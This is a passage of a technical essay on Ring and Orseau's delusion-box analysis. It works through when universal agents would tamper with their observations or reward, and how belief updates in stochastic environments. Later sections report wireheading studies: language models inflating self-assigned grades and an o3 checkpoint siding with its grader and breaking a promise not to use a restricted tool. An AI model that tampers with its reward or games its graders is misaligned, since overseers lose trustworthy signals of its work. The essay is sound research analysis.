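Ring and Orseau use this agreement to argue that overwriting cannot push the remaining weight ρ(Q_h) below ρ(Q_B). The correct lower limit is the weight of only those members of Q_B that are still consistent when overwriting begins.

Programs that let some of the inner output through provide a mixture of evidence. If dₜ sets the first five bits to 0, all members of Q_B agree about those bits but may disagree about the other five. If dₜ flips every bit, they disagree as much as they would under the identity. Flipping is still a good test for a box when the agent can already predict the inner output. Suppose both versions of an inner environment lead the agent to expect 0110010111. Observing 1001101000 after a command to flip every bit then eliminates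 the plain version and leaves the one with a box. If the agent had no idea what the inner output would be, it couldn't tell that the string had been flipped.

Overwriting also leaves part of the definition untested. Some environments display whatever the agent commands, but the command also affects what happens next. Such an environment lies outside Q_B, but a series of overwriting commands may never reveal this. The agent has to return to the identity and check whether its commands affected the inner environment.

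Hibbard describes this test in the longer version of his example. The environment has three hidden bits, s, r and v. At each step, the new s is 1 if exactly one of the old r and v was 1, the new r is the old s, and the new v is the old r. There is also a 1% chance that the new s is reversed. The agent observes s and v, unless it overwrites them with two bits of its own choosing. Without overwriting, it normally observes a cycle of seven pairs: 10, 00, 11, 10, 11, 01, 01. Two bits have only four possible values, too few to track a seven-step cycle, so the agent has to infer that the environment has another hidden bit.

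If the agent overwrites its observations for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually resumes where it would have been without the interruption. Something must have tracked the cycle's position while the agent was observing bits it had chosen. Hibbard takes this as evidence that the environment stores its state separately from the observations. This evidence is needed to distinguish a delusion box from commands that change the environment itself.

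All of these tests concern one command code, which the agent does not know in advance. An action that means "output 1111100000" under one code may mean "flip every bit" under another. If Q_B includes boxes with many different codes, the same action can have different effects in different boxes. Each code then has its own class, and an observation supports only the codes under which the action should have produced it.

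### A 10-bit command

A constructed example shows how strong the evidence from overwriting can be. It uses a single command code and divides the environments into three groups after some history. The box class has weight 0.01. A rival environment outside the class, with weight 0.0001, obeys every command the agent will send but would disobey at least one other. The remaining 0.9899 belongs to environments without a box, which spread their predictions evenly over all 1,024 ten-bit strings.

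The agent commands the box to output a particular string and then observes that string. The box class and the rival both predicted it and keep all their weight. Only one in 1,024 of the remaining environments by weight made the same prediction, so their total falls to 0.9899 / 1,024, or about 0.000967. The posterior of the box class is now

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0001 + 0.000967) ≈ 0.904

The agent then commands a second string, with the predictions of the remaining environments again spread evenly, and the box outputs it.

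| Stage | Box class | Rival | All others | Posterior of the box class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any command | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9899 | 0.010 |
| After one success | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000967 | 0.904 |
| After two successes | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00000094 | 0.990 |
| Limit after further successes | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.990 (100/101) |

Before the first command, the agent assigns success a probability of about 1.1%, the combined weight of the environments that predict it. If the command fails, which has a probability of about 98.9%, the posterior of the box class drops to zero. The expected posterior over both outcomes is still 0.01, as Bayes' rule requires. The example therefore describes what happens when a box exists and the agent tries it, without implying that the agent would choose to.

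The commanded string is the agent's best single prediction from the start, with a probability of about 0.011, compared with about 0.001 for any other string. When the string appears, the agent's belief in the box therefore rises from 1% to 90% without a prediction error. Ring and Orseau describe the prediction-seeking agent's progress towards Q_B by counting errors, which does not capture this change in belief.

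The strength of the evidence depends on how improbable the string would be if there were no box. Suppose environments with half of the remaining weight predicted the commanded string, perhaps because the agent ordered a black picture in a room that was probably dark. A success would then raise the box class from 1% to only about 2%. If the predictions are instead spread evenly over the possible strings, each bit the agent dictates doubles the odds of the box class against the environments without a box. In this example, seven bits would have been enough to give the box class a majority, at about 56%.

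By the same calculation, if a wrapper of c bits gives the box class a starting share of about 2^(−c), the class becomes about as probable as the environments without a box after about c successfully dictated bits, provided that the predictions of the environments without a box stay evenly spread. With 10-bit commands, a starting share of 2^(−20) takes two commands to overcome, and a share of 2^(−100) takes ten. A language in which boxes are awkward to describe can therefore make their starting share tiny without requiring many commands to overcome it.

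### Rivals that no command removes

The rival environment keeps its weight after every successful command, because the agent never sends a command that would fail in the rival environment. The posterior of the box class can approach 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0001), or 100/101, but cannot exceed it. This is a case of the general limit for the posterior of a class.

Rivals of this kind are unavoidable under the universal prior. Let k be the number of bits needed to add one exception to a program, such as "ignore this particular command at step 500". If the agent never sends that command at that step, adding the exception to each consistent member of Q_B gives an environment outside the class that is also consistent. Its weight is 2^(−k) times that of the original. The posterior of Q_B can therefore be at most

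1 / (1 + 2^(−k))

For an exception that takes ten bits to describe, the ceiling is about 0.999. More exploration cannot remove the ceiling entirely, because the exception may concern the past. The agent sent only one command at step 1. An environment that would have ignored any other command at that step remains consistent with the agent's observations, whatever the agent does later.

An exception in the past does not affect the agent's choices, since the environment now responds exactly as a box does. An analyst could reasonably widen the class to include every environment that behaves as a box from the present step onwards. This would remove the rival environments with past exceptions, but not those with exceptions for future commands that the agent will never send.

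Hibbard states that exploration can bring P(DB) arbitrarily close to 1, which is too strong for a universal agent and a class defined by behaviour. Ring and Orseau assume only that P(DB) becomes high enough for each kind of agent to prefer the box. Hibbard's 2015 example avoids the ceiling on P(DB) because its agent plans with the single most probable model instead of a weighted sum of all consistent ones. A rival model with an extra exception is longer and therefore less probable, so the agent leaves it out of its plans even though no observation has contradicted it.

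## What four kinds of agent do once they believe in the box

Ring and Orseau compare four universal agents that share a prior and a decision rule but have different utility functions and horizons. They claim that agents seeking reward, a goal or correct predictions will use a delusion box (Statements 1 to 3), and that an agent seeking knowledge will not use it consistently (Statement 4). They call their support for these statements "arguments", not proofs, and Hibbard also notes that the arguments for the first three look formal but are not complete proofs. At this stage nothing can modify or destroy the agents, so using the box poses no risk to them.

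In the table below, P is the agent's belief in the box, P(DB), and r is the reward per step it expects if it leaves the box alone. For the goal-seeking agent, n is the length of the shortest string of observations that satisfies the goal, and l is the number of actions needed to reach the goal without the box.

| Agent | Utility of a history | Steps that count | Condition for using the box |
|---|---|---|---|
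| Reward-seeking | The latest reward | All equally, up to m steps ahead | P > 1 / (2 − r) |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when it reaches the goal, otherwise 0 | All, with the weight halving at each step | P > 2^(n − l) |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 for a correct prediction, otherwise 0 | All equally, up to m steps ahead | The box class holds more than half of the remaining weight |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) | Only the step exactly m steps ahead | None (Statement 4 argues against consistent use) |

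### The reward-seeking agent

The reward is part of the observation, so a box program can set it to 1, the maximum, and pass on everything else unchanged. Ring and Orseau compare this with human drug use, but point out that the agent can still reason and receive information from the world.

Every step within the horizon has the same weight, so we can compare the average reward per step. Suppose the agent always sends the program that sets the reward to 1. It then receives 1 in environments with a box and at least 0 in the others, so its expected reward is at least

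P · 1 + (1 − P) · 0 = P

If it never sends the program, it expects r in environments with a box and at most 1 in the others. Its expected reward is then at most

P · r + (1 − P) · 1 = 1 − P(1 − r)

The first value is larger than the second when P(2 − r) > 1, which gives

P > 1 / (2 − r)

Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent will use the box by the time its belief passes this threshold. The threshold is 0.667 for r = 0.5, 0.909 for r = 0.9 and 0.995 for r = 0.995. It is never below one half, and it approaches 1 as r does, because the box can add little when the ordinary reward is already close to the maximum.

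In the earlier example of 10-bit commands, the agent's belief in the box rose to 0.904 after one successful command and 0.990 after two. One success is therefore enough for an agent that expects r = 0.5 without the box, but not quite enough for one that expects r = 0.9. Two successes are enough for r = 0.9, but no number is enough for r = 0.995, because a rival environment that obeys every command the agent actually sends keeps the belief below 100/101. The condition can be met only if r is below 0.99.

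That ceiling matters less than it seems, because the rival obeys the command to set the reward to 1 just as a box would. For this decision, we can therefore add its weight to the box class's. The probability that the environment will obey is then about 0.913 after one success, above the threshold of 0.909, and about 0.9999 after two, above the threshold of 0.995.

Ring and Orseau add that a Gödel machine would not avoid the box either. A Gödel machine is Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. If its utility is the reward it observes, it has a reason to use the box once it proves that the box increases that reward.

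### The cost of a failed command

The threshold of 1 / (2 − r) is sufficient but not necessary, because it compares the worst possible result of sending the program with the best possible result of not sending it. It would be necessary only if, in environments without a box, sending the program made the agent lose a full reward of 1 at every step.

Let c be the average reward per step that the agent would actually lose by sending the program in those environments. In environments with a box it gains 1 − r per step. Sending the program is better when P(1 − r) > (1 − P)c, or

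P > c / (1 − r + c)

When c = 1, this is Ring and Orseau's threshold. If box commands are harmless where there is no box, then c = 0 and any positive belief in the box is enough, as long as r is below 1. If using them there reduces the agent's reward from r to 0, then c = r and the belief must exceed r.

| Expected reward r | No loss | Loss of 0.01 per step | Loss of all reward (c = r) | Loss of 1 per step |
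|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | any positive belief | 0.020 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | any positive belief | 0.091 | 0.9 | 0.909 |
| 0.995 | any positive belief | 0.667 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

The column for a loss of 0.01 also applies to an agent that plans a hundred steps ahead and tries the program once. If the program works, the agent keeps using it; if not, the agent loses at most one full reward and returns to its ordinary actions. Ring and Orseau compare only constant use with no use, but their decision rule also lets the agent stop after a failed attempt, provided the attempt does no lasting damage. An agent with an expected reward of 0.9 then needs a belief of only about 9% to try the program.

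How much the agent gains depends on what the box can do. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) uses a toy model with whole-number rewards from −3 to 3, in which the agent's reward signal can be left unchanged, reversed in sign, fixed at −3 or fixed at 3. Only the last setting guarantees the maximum reward in every inner state, so an agent that can reach it has no reward-based reason to care which inner state it is in.

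Aslanides demonstrates the behaviour of a reward planner, a version of AIXI, in a small maze. One tile changes the agent's sensors so that every later reward is the largest whole number JavaScript handles safely, about 10^16. The agent first searched the maze for the ordinary source of reward. Once the tile came within the agent's six-step planning horizon, it abandoned the search and went straight there. Every action then gave the same reward, so the agent had no reason to prefer one to another.

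The demonstration does not test Ring and Orseau's threshold, which depends on a maximum reward of 1. The ordinary source in Aslanides's mazes gives a reward of 100, so a chance of roughly one in 10^14 that the tile worked would have been enough to make it attractive.

### The goal-seeking agent

The goal-seeking agent can reach its goal only once. The function that recognises the goal takes only observations as input, so a robot meant to climb a mountain might have the goal of observing a certain series of altimeter readings. A delusion box could produce those readings at the foot of the mountain.

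The horizon function w(t, k) = 2^(t − k) halves the value of success with every step of delay. If the box exists, the agent can command the n observations it needs, so the value of using the box is at least P · 2^(−n). Without the box, the agent needs l actions, and the value is at most 2^(−l). The number l can't be smaller than n, because each action brings only one observation. (The horizon function gives the next step a weight of 1, so both values should strictly be doubled, but this does not affect the comparison.) The agent prefers the box when

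P > 2^(n − l)

Suppose three observations would satisfy the goal and reaching it in the inner environment takes ten actions. The threshold is then 2^(−7), or about 0.0078. In the example of 10-bit commands, the agent's belief in the box was 0.01 before it had sent any command, so a goal-seeking agent would try the box without having seen it work. If reaching the goal took four actions, the threshold would be one half. If it took three, the box would save no time and no belief could exceed the threshold.

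Here too the condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the value of using the box leaves out anything the agent could still gain after a failed attempt. If a failed attempt uses up only one step and the agent can then still reach the goal in ten actions, the threshold in the example falls to 1/255, or about 0.004. If the agent has no way to reach the goal without the box, any positive belief is enough.

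These low thresholds depend on the agent's extreme impatience. If each step of delay reduced the value of success by only 1%, saving seven steps would matter much less. The threshold would be 0.99^7, or about 0.93, if a failed attempt ruined the agent's chances, and about 0.12 if it only delayed the agent by one step. Statement 2 depends on how steeply the agent discounts the future as well as on the two lengths.

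The argument also gives the goal-seeking agent no reason to keep using the box once its observations have satisfied the goal. Every later utility is 0, so all actions are equally good, and the fixed ordering of actions decides what the agent does. Ring and Orseau nevertheless write that only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids using the box constantly, but their argument supports the goal-seeking agent using it only for n steps.

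### The prediction-seeking agent

The prediction-seeking agent gains utility only from correct predictions, so it has a reason to make its observations predictable, whatever they show. If it commands the box to output zeros, it can predict them correctly.

Ring and Orseau's argument for Statement 3 relies on wrongly extending the error bound from a single environment to the whole box class. Without that step, the argument describes what the agent would do if most of its belief were in the box class, but does not show that the agent would come to hold that belief.

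The error bound applies to the class once overwriting begins, because every remaining member then predicts the commanded string. If the box is real, the agent can make at most log₂(1 / P) further errors while it overwrites, where P is its belief in the box. If P is above one half, the bound is below 1, so the agent makes no errors. If P is 0.01, it makes at most six.

Let p be the probability that the agent's best prediction will be correct if it does not overwrite its observation. If it does overwrite the observation, it can predict the string it commanded and be right with probability at least P. An agent that looks one step ahead will therefore use the box if P > p, so 1/2 is still the wrong threshold for P.

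In the example of 10-bit commands, suppose that all 1,024 strings are equally likely if the agent leaves the box alone. Its best prediction then has about a 0.001 chance of being right. Sending a command raises this to about 0.011, even if the agent gives the box only a 1% chance of existing. Such an agent would use the box long before it thought the box more likely than not to exist.

An agent that thinks the box probably exists may also have a reason not to use it. Suppose P is 0.6 and the agent can predict the inner environment with probability 0.99. If environments without a box respond unpredictably to the command, sending it lowers the chance of a correct prediction to little more than 0.6. With a longer horizon, one attempt might still be worthwhile, because success would remove the 1% chance of error at every later step.

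The box can save the agent only a limited number of errors, because the halving bound limits how many the agent makes even if it never touches the box. An agent that has already learned to predict the inner environment has almost nothing to gain. The reward-seeking agent can keep gaining, because learning more about the inner environment need not raise its ordinary reward, and the box can add 1 − r at every step.

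For each of the four agents, Ring and Orseau also define a version that knows the true environment and uses it for planning. The prediction-seeking version still makes its predictions with the prior ρ, so it knows in advance where those predictions will fail and can program the box to prevent the errors. If it also predicted with the true environment, it would know every future observation of a deterministic environment and have no use for the box.

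Ring and Orseau say that the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents blind themselves by replacing the inner environment's output with their own values. The prediction-seeking agent could let some bits through, but it would risk an error on any bit it couldn't already predict with certainty, and the bits it could predict would teach it nothing new.

### The knowledge-seeking agent

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) introduced an agent that needs no teacher to define its rewards and aims only to explore its world completely. Orseau describes it as halfway between Solomonoff's theory of prediction and AIXI. In Orseau and Ring's version, the utility of a history is −ρ(h), so it rises whenever an observation rules out environments. This utility lies between −1 and 0 instead of the usual 0 to 1, but adding 1 to it would not change any choice. The horizon function counts only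 the utility exactly m steps ahead, so the agent tries to minimize the total weight of the environments that remain at that step.

The calculation is simplest when the next step is the one that counts. After action a, the agent observes o with probability ρ(o | ha), and the weight that remains is ρ(h) · ρ(o | ha). Averaging over all observations gives an expected remaining weight of

ρ(h) · the sum over o of ρ(o | ha)²

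The agent chooses the action with the smallest sum of squares. If it is certain of the next observation, the sum is 1 and it expects to eliminate nothing. With two equally likely observations the sum is 1/2, and with 1,024 it is 1/1,024. Ring and Orseau describe this as maximising the entropy of the inputs, a measure of how unpredictable they are. Aslanides distinguishes a "Square" agent, which minimises the sum of squares, from a "Shannon" agent, which maximises entropy in the strict sense. Both favour actions with many equally likely results.

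An agent that believes in the box can predict the result of overwriting. In the example of 10-bit commands, its belief in the box is 0.904 after one success. Another overwriting command would preserve about 83% of the remaining weight on average. Leaving the box alone would preserve about 0.1% if the inner environment's next output is equally likely to be any of the 1,024 strings. The knowledge-seeking agent therefore goes back to observing the inner environment, while the prediction-seeking agent would keep sending commands.

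Statement 4 extends this reasoning to the long run. Overwriting cannot reduce the remaining weight below that of the members of Q_B still consistent when it begins, but observing the inner environment can reduce it towards ρ(q_b), the weight of the true environment alone. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent will not use the box consistently.

The agent may still use the box as an experiment. Suppose it can already predict the inner environment but gives equal weight to a version with a box and a version without one. Only a box command can distinguish the two, and the result rules out one of them, and with it half of the weight.

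Ring and Orseau's argument also applies only to programs that discard information, which a program that flips every bit does not do. If the agent knows that the box applies the programs it is sent, a flipped observation rules out the same inner environments as the original would. The agent could send such programs forever without learning any less about the inner environment, and it might learn more by eliminating rival environments that don't apply a particular program. Statement 4 therefore gives the agent a reason to avoid constant overwriting, but not a reason to avoid the box.

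It also assumes that the agent has something left to learn from the inner environment. If the inner environment outputs only zeros and the agent is already nearly certain of this, observing the zeros teaches it almost nothing, so it would lose very little knowledge by overwriting them.

Statement 4 concerns the version of the agent that already knows its environment. It can still seek knowledge in the required sense, because knowing the environment changes only the probabilities it uses for planning, and its utility still depends on how much weight remains under the original prior ρ. It therefore knows which actions will lead to the observations that eliminate the most weight.

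In their discussion, Ring and Orseau extend the conclusion to the learning version of the knowledge-seeking agent, which they say is the only one of the four learners to avoid constant use of the box. This claim relies on their expectation that each learner will eventually behave like the version that knows its environment. Orseau supports this expectation for the knowledge-seeking agent by proving strong asymptotic optimality for a class of horizon functions, which means that the value the agent achieves converges to the best possible value. The expectation is less secure for AIXI, which Orseau notes can settle on suboptimal behaviour. Statement 1 does not depend on this expectation, because its argument uses the learner's own belief in the box.

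These results are for deterministic environments. When chance is involved, an unpredictable observation may contain no information about which environment is true, so *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau et al.) defines a version of the knowledge-seeking agent that does not treat noise as information.

Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, since it takes an interest in every part of its environment. Hibbard objects that its utility and horizon functions are very specialised, and people will want agents that do many other things. The knowledge-seeking agent resists overwriting because overwriting interferes with gaining knowledge, which is all it values. An agent built to deliver parcels or cure diseases would need some other reason to resist.

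### When the agent controls its reward

The four arguments combine a claim about what the agent believes with a claim about what it would do. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) remove the uncertainty about the box and give the agent control of its reward from the start. They use a partially observable Markov decision process, a model in which the agent's actions change a hidden state and its observations depend on that state. The reward is calculated from the observation, so an action that changes the observation directly can also change the reward.

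They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that three conditions hold:

- One action, the wireheading action, always gives an expected reward of 1.
- Every action that affects observations only by changing the state gives an expected reward of at most r, where r is less than 1.
- The wireheading action is available in every state.

Under these conditions, they prove that the wireheading action is always strictly better than any action of the second kind. Let γ be the discount factor, which is at least 0 and less than 1, so that a reward received k steps later counts γ^k as much. Taking the wireheading action forever is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ), which is also the highest value possible. Working on the task for one step gives at most r now and at most γ / (1 − γ) from all later steps. The difference is at least

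1 / (1 − γ) − r − γ / (1 − γ) = 1 − r

The reward-seeking agent expects the same gain per step from a box that exists. When P is 1, failed commands no longer matter, and the box is better whenever r is less than 1. The lemma shows which action is best under these conditions, but not how an agent would discover it.

Africa and Ting apply the lemma to a language model that grades its own work. Each action consists of an answer and a grade between 0 and 1, and the reward is the grade. The grade corresponds to the box program and the answer to the inner action. The model can get the maximum reward by giving any answer a grade of 1. It therefore loses no reward by inflating the grade, but doing so doesn't require a bad answer.

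### Experiments with self-grading models

Africa and Ting tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two small language models, on three tasks. The models had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. The score for a summary was ROUGE, which measures how much its wording overlaps with that of a reference summary. The experiment had three conditions:

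- In the Control condition, the reward was the external score for the answer.
- In the Honest condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the reward was still the external score.
- In the Selfgrade condition, the model's own grade was the reward.

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so they differed only in whether the grade determined the reward. Training ran for 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. It used REINFORCE, which compares each reward with a running average and makes the model's output more likely if the reward was above that average.

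In the Selfgrade condition, the reward for Llama's summaries rose to about 0.95, while their external score was about 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average external score. For summaries, it was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition. The models overrated their summaries considerably even when the grade didn't affect the reward. Control of the reward accounts for the remaining 0.37, approximately.

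On film reviews, inflation was only about 0.20 in the Selfgrade condition. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks encourage inflation because the model is less likely to earn a high reward honestly. A simpler explanation may be the limit on inflation, which can't exceed 1 minus the external score. A model that classifies 80% of the reviews correctly can inflate its grades by at most 0.20. The smaller figure may therefore reflect better answers rather than lower self-assigned grades.

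Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic problems right in the Selfgrade condition while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting propose that capable models may treat task performance and grade inflation as additive sources of reward. In this condition, however, a correct answer added nothing to the reward unless it changed the grade. Mistral may have kept its arithmetic ability because little in the training worked against it.

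The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce grade inflation when the grade determines the reward. It covers only two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and one very simple form of control. Africa and Ting acknowledge that larger models may resist inflation or exploit it more subtly.

### Explicit planners and reward-trained models

These results don't show that Llama or Mistral reasoned as AIXI does. A universal agent calculates the expected reward of each action, including actions it has never taken, and chooses the best. REINFORCE changes a model after it has acted, by making outputs that received an above-average reward more likely. Llama was overconfident at first, so it would already have given many high grades for training to reinforce. It could therefore learn to give high grades without representing the fact that grades determine rewards. A reward planner chooses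 the box once the expected gain is large enough, but a trained model may need to find a way of controlling its reward by chance before training can reinforce it.

Some researchers expect the difference to shrink as models become more capable. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that a simple agent may associate high rewards with the actions its designers want, while a smarter one may realise that tampering with the reward is the best policy. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) observes that people can easily see how tampering would increase reward, and finds no principled reason why an advanced system designed to maximise reward could not do the same. This establishes that a reward-maximising system could find the opportunity, but not whether training with rewards produces a system that tries to maximise them.

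In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues test whether a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what a grader rewards. They train two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader prefers a certain style of code and another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers the opposite style. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. If each copy then writes code in the style its supposed grader prefers, the model's beliefs about the grader have influenced its behaviour.

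They applied this test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Later versions tended to side with the grader more, while preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. In a further test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded had much more effect on whether it kept its promise in the late version than in the early one.

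This is closer to the reward-seeking agent's behaviour than grade inflation is, because a change in belief alone changes what the model does, but it still falls short of explicit reward planning. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other aim. They point out that a model can also exploit a flaw in its reward through a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult software tests, without considering the grader. Africa and Ting's models may have inflated their grades through such a habit, since the experiment changed how the reward was set but did not separately change what the models believed about it.

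## When environments involve chance

So far, every environment has produced exactly one observation for a given sequence of actions, and a single wrong prediction removed it. Many real mechanisms are less predictable. A delusion box might ignore one command in twenty, and an environment without a box will sometimes produce the commanded observation by luck. An environment ν that involves chance gives each observation o a probability ν(o | ha) after history h and action a. If this probability is small but above zero, observing o counts against ν without ruling it out. Sunehag and Hutter point out that such an environment may never reach probability zero, even if its predictions are far from the truth.

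An environment ν that involves chance is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic environments, each with its own fixed list of coin flips, and elimination still works inside that mixture. If ν is a fair coin, each flip eliminates the members whose lists have the other result, which hold half of the remaining weight. After n flips, 2^(−n) of ν's original weight is left, and this share keeps shrinking even if ν is the true environment. The halving bound no longer helps because it requires a true program of positive weight, and each infinite list of flips has weight zero within the mixture.

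It is simpler to treat ν as one hypothesis and record how much of its weight survives. This share is the probability that ν gives to all the observations in h, given the actions in h:

ν(h) = ν(o₁ | a₁) · ν(o₂ | a₁o₁a₂) · ν(o₃ | a₁o₁a₂o₂a₃) · …

### Posterior odds

The total weight ρ(h) is now the sum of w(ν) · ν(h) over all environments, and the posterior of ν is w(ν) · ν(h) / ρ(h). In a comparison of ν with another environment μ, the total cancels:

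posterior odds of ν against μ = (w(ν) / w(μ)) · (ν(h) / μ(h))

The first factor is the prior odds and the second is the likelihood ratio. Each new observation multiplies the odds by ν(o | ha) / μ(o | ha). Eliminating ν is the special case in which this factor is 0. If two deterministic environments are both consistent with an observation, the factor is 1, which is why the ratio between their weights never changed.

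*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter) gives the same rule for a single environment, whose weight the agent multiplies by ν(o | ha) / ρ(o | ha). An environment therefore gains weight whenever it gave the observation a higher probability than the agent did. The posterior of an environment that involves chance can rise and fall many times, unlike that of a deterministic environment.

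For two classes C and D, the average likelihood takes the place of the likelihood:

posterior odds of C against D = (w(C) / w(D)) · (average of ν(h) in C / average of ν(h) in D)

Each average weights the members of a class by their prior weights. If the members are deterministic, the average is the fraction of the class's prior weight that belongs to members still consistent with the history.

### The long-run odds of a false environment

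Let μ be the true environment, ν a rival, and Z = ν(h) / μ(h) the likelihood ratio after history h. Whatever action a the agent takes next, the expected value of the new ratio is

sum over o of μ(o | ha) · Z · ν(o | ha) / μ(o | ha) = Z · (sum over o of ν(o | ha)) ≤ Z

The sums cover only observations that are possible under μ, so their probabilities under ν add up to at most 1. The odds of ν relative to μ are therefore a non-negative supermartingale, meaning a quantity that is never negative and whose expected next value never exceeds its present value. By a theorem of Joseph Doob, such a quantity converges to a finite limit with probability 1. A rival ν can fit the data better than the true environment μ for a while, but with probability 1 its odds neither grow without limit nor oscillate forever.

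The expected ratio can stay at 1 while the ratio itself almost certainly falls toward 0. Suppose μ is a fair coin and ν gives heads a probability of 95%. Heads multiplies the ratio by 1.9 and tails multiplies it by 0.1, so the average factor is exactly 1. But one head and one tail multiply it by 0.19, and after ten of each it is about 0.00000006. The average stays at 1 because the ratio grows very large on a few very unlikely sequences made up almost entirely of heads.

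The limit can also be positive. Suppose instead that ν gives heads a probability of 1/2 + g, where g shrinks over time. The expected change in the logarithm of the ratio at each step is then ½ ln(1 − 4g²), or roughly −2g². If g shrinks like 1/t, the sum of g² over all steps is finite and the ratio settles at a positive value. If g shrinks like 1/√t, the sum is infinite and the ratio goes to zero. ν's prediction for the next flip approaches the true one in both cases, but the remaining differences provide enough evidence over the whole future to reject ν only in the second.

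Sunehag and Hutter use a general form of this result, which holds for any rival and any fixed policy. With probability 1, either the rival's likelihood ratio goes to zero or its predictions merge with those of the true environment, meaning that the total variation distance between them goes to zero. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two environments assign to any event, including events that depend on the whole infinite future. A box and its plain version merge trivially if the agent always sends the identity program.

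### Guarantees about prediction

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the classical theorem on merging, which concerns the agent's overall predictions rather than those of one rival. As Sunehag and Hutter state it, the theorem assumes that the true distribution over infinite sequences is absolutely continuous with respect to the agent's prior, meaning that any event to which the agent assigns probability zero really has probability zero. The agent's predictions then merge with the true ones with probability 1.

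Realizability is enough to satisfy the condition. If the true environment has positive weight w(μ), the agent gives every event at least w(μ) times its true probability, so an event with positive true probability cannot have zero probability for the agent. The theorem applies only to sequences that arise under the agent's own policy, and it gives no rate of convergence.

A bound on the total error fills that gap. Because ρ(h) includes the term w(μ) · μ(h), the ratio μ(h) / ρ(h) is never more than 1 / w(μ). The logarithm of this ratio is a sum with one term for each step, and the expected value of each term, given the history and action before it, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the agent's:

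D = sum over o of μ(o | ha) · ln( μ(o | ha) / ρ(o | ha) )

D is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Adding up all the steps gives

expected total of D over all steps ≤ ln(1 / w(μ))

For a one-bit observation, if the agent's probability of a 1 is wrong by 0.1 or more, D is at least 0.02. With w(μ) = 2^(−100), the bound is about 69.3, so the expected number of steps with an error that large is below 3,500, however long the agent runs. The halving bound limited the number of wrong guesses. No such limit is possible here, because even an agent that knows a coin is fair will guess about half of the flips wrong. The new bound limits only how far the agent's probabilities are from the true ones.

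### Excluding environments by a threshold

An agent with a finite list of environments can bring back a form of elimination by excluding any environment that fits much worse than its competitors. Sunehag and Hutter fix a threshold z between 0 and 1 before the first step. After each observation, they permanently exclude ν if

ν(h) / (the highest likelihood of any environment on the original list) < z

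With z = 0.01, for example, the agent excludes an environment once another assigns the history more than a hundred times the probability. It then plans for the remaining environment with the highest expected reward.

This rule can exclude the truth, because an unlucky run of observations may favour a rival. Doob's inequality limits the risk. If a non-negative supermartingale starts at 1, the probability that it ever reaches 1/z is at most z. Each rival's likelihood ratio against the truth is such a quantity, and the rule excludes the truth only if at least one of these ratios exceeds 1/z. With N environments on the list there are N − 1 rivals, so

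probability that the truth is never excluded ≥ 1 − z · (N − 1)

As long as the agent never excludes the true environment, every other candidate is eventually excluded or its predictions merge with those of the true environment under the agent's policy. Sunehag and Hutter show that the value the agent achieves then comes within any chosen distance of the optimum and stays there.

With ten environments and a threshold of z = 0.001, the success probability is at least 99.1%. With a thousand environments, the same threshold guarantees a success probability of only 0.1%, and for an infinite list the formula gives no guarantee at any fixed threshold.

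The bound would no longer depend on N if the agent compared each environment with the weighted average ρ(h) instead of the best competitor. The ratio ρ(h) / μ(h) is also a non-negative supermartingale and starts at no more than 1, so the agent would exclude the true environment with probability at most z, even if the list were infinite.

In the deterministic case, the posterior of the true environment never fell below its prior weight. When environments involve chance, unlucky observations can make it do so. The posterior equals w(μ) divided by ρ(h) / μ(h), so by the same calculation, the probability that it ever falls to a hundredth of the prior weight is at most 1%.

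### A box that obeys 95% of commands

These tools apply to an unreliable delusion box. The deterministic definition of the box class requires every command to work, so the class must be widened to include boxes that sometimes fail. Suppose each command specifies one bit, which a box produces 95% of the time and environments without a box produce half of the time. Each success then multiplies the odds of a box by 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, and each failure multiplies them by 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1.

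If the box is real, the average gain per test, measured as the base-2 logarithm of the odds, is

0.95 · log₂ 1.9 + 0.05 · log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.71 bits

Suppose the agent starts with odds of 1:99, a belief of 1%. To reach odds of 2:1, it must multiply its odds by 198, which takes 7.63 bits of evidence. At 0.71 bits per test, it needs about 11 tests. With a perfectly reliable box, each success would double the odds, and the agent would need eight.

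| Results so far | Odds of a box | Belief in a box |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1:99 | 0.010 |
| 5 successes | 0.25:1 | 0.200 |
| 9 successes | 3.26:1 | 0.765 |
| 9 successes, then 1 failure | 0.33:1 | 0.246 |
| 12 successes, 1 failure | 2.24:1 | 0.691 |
| 19 successes, 1 failure | 200:1 | 0.995 |

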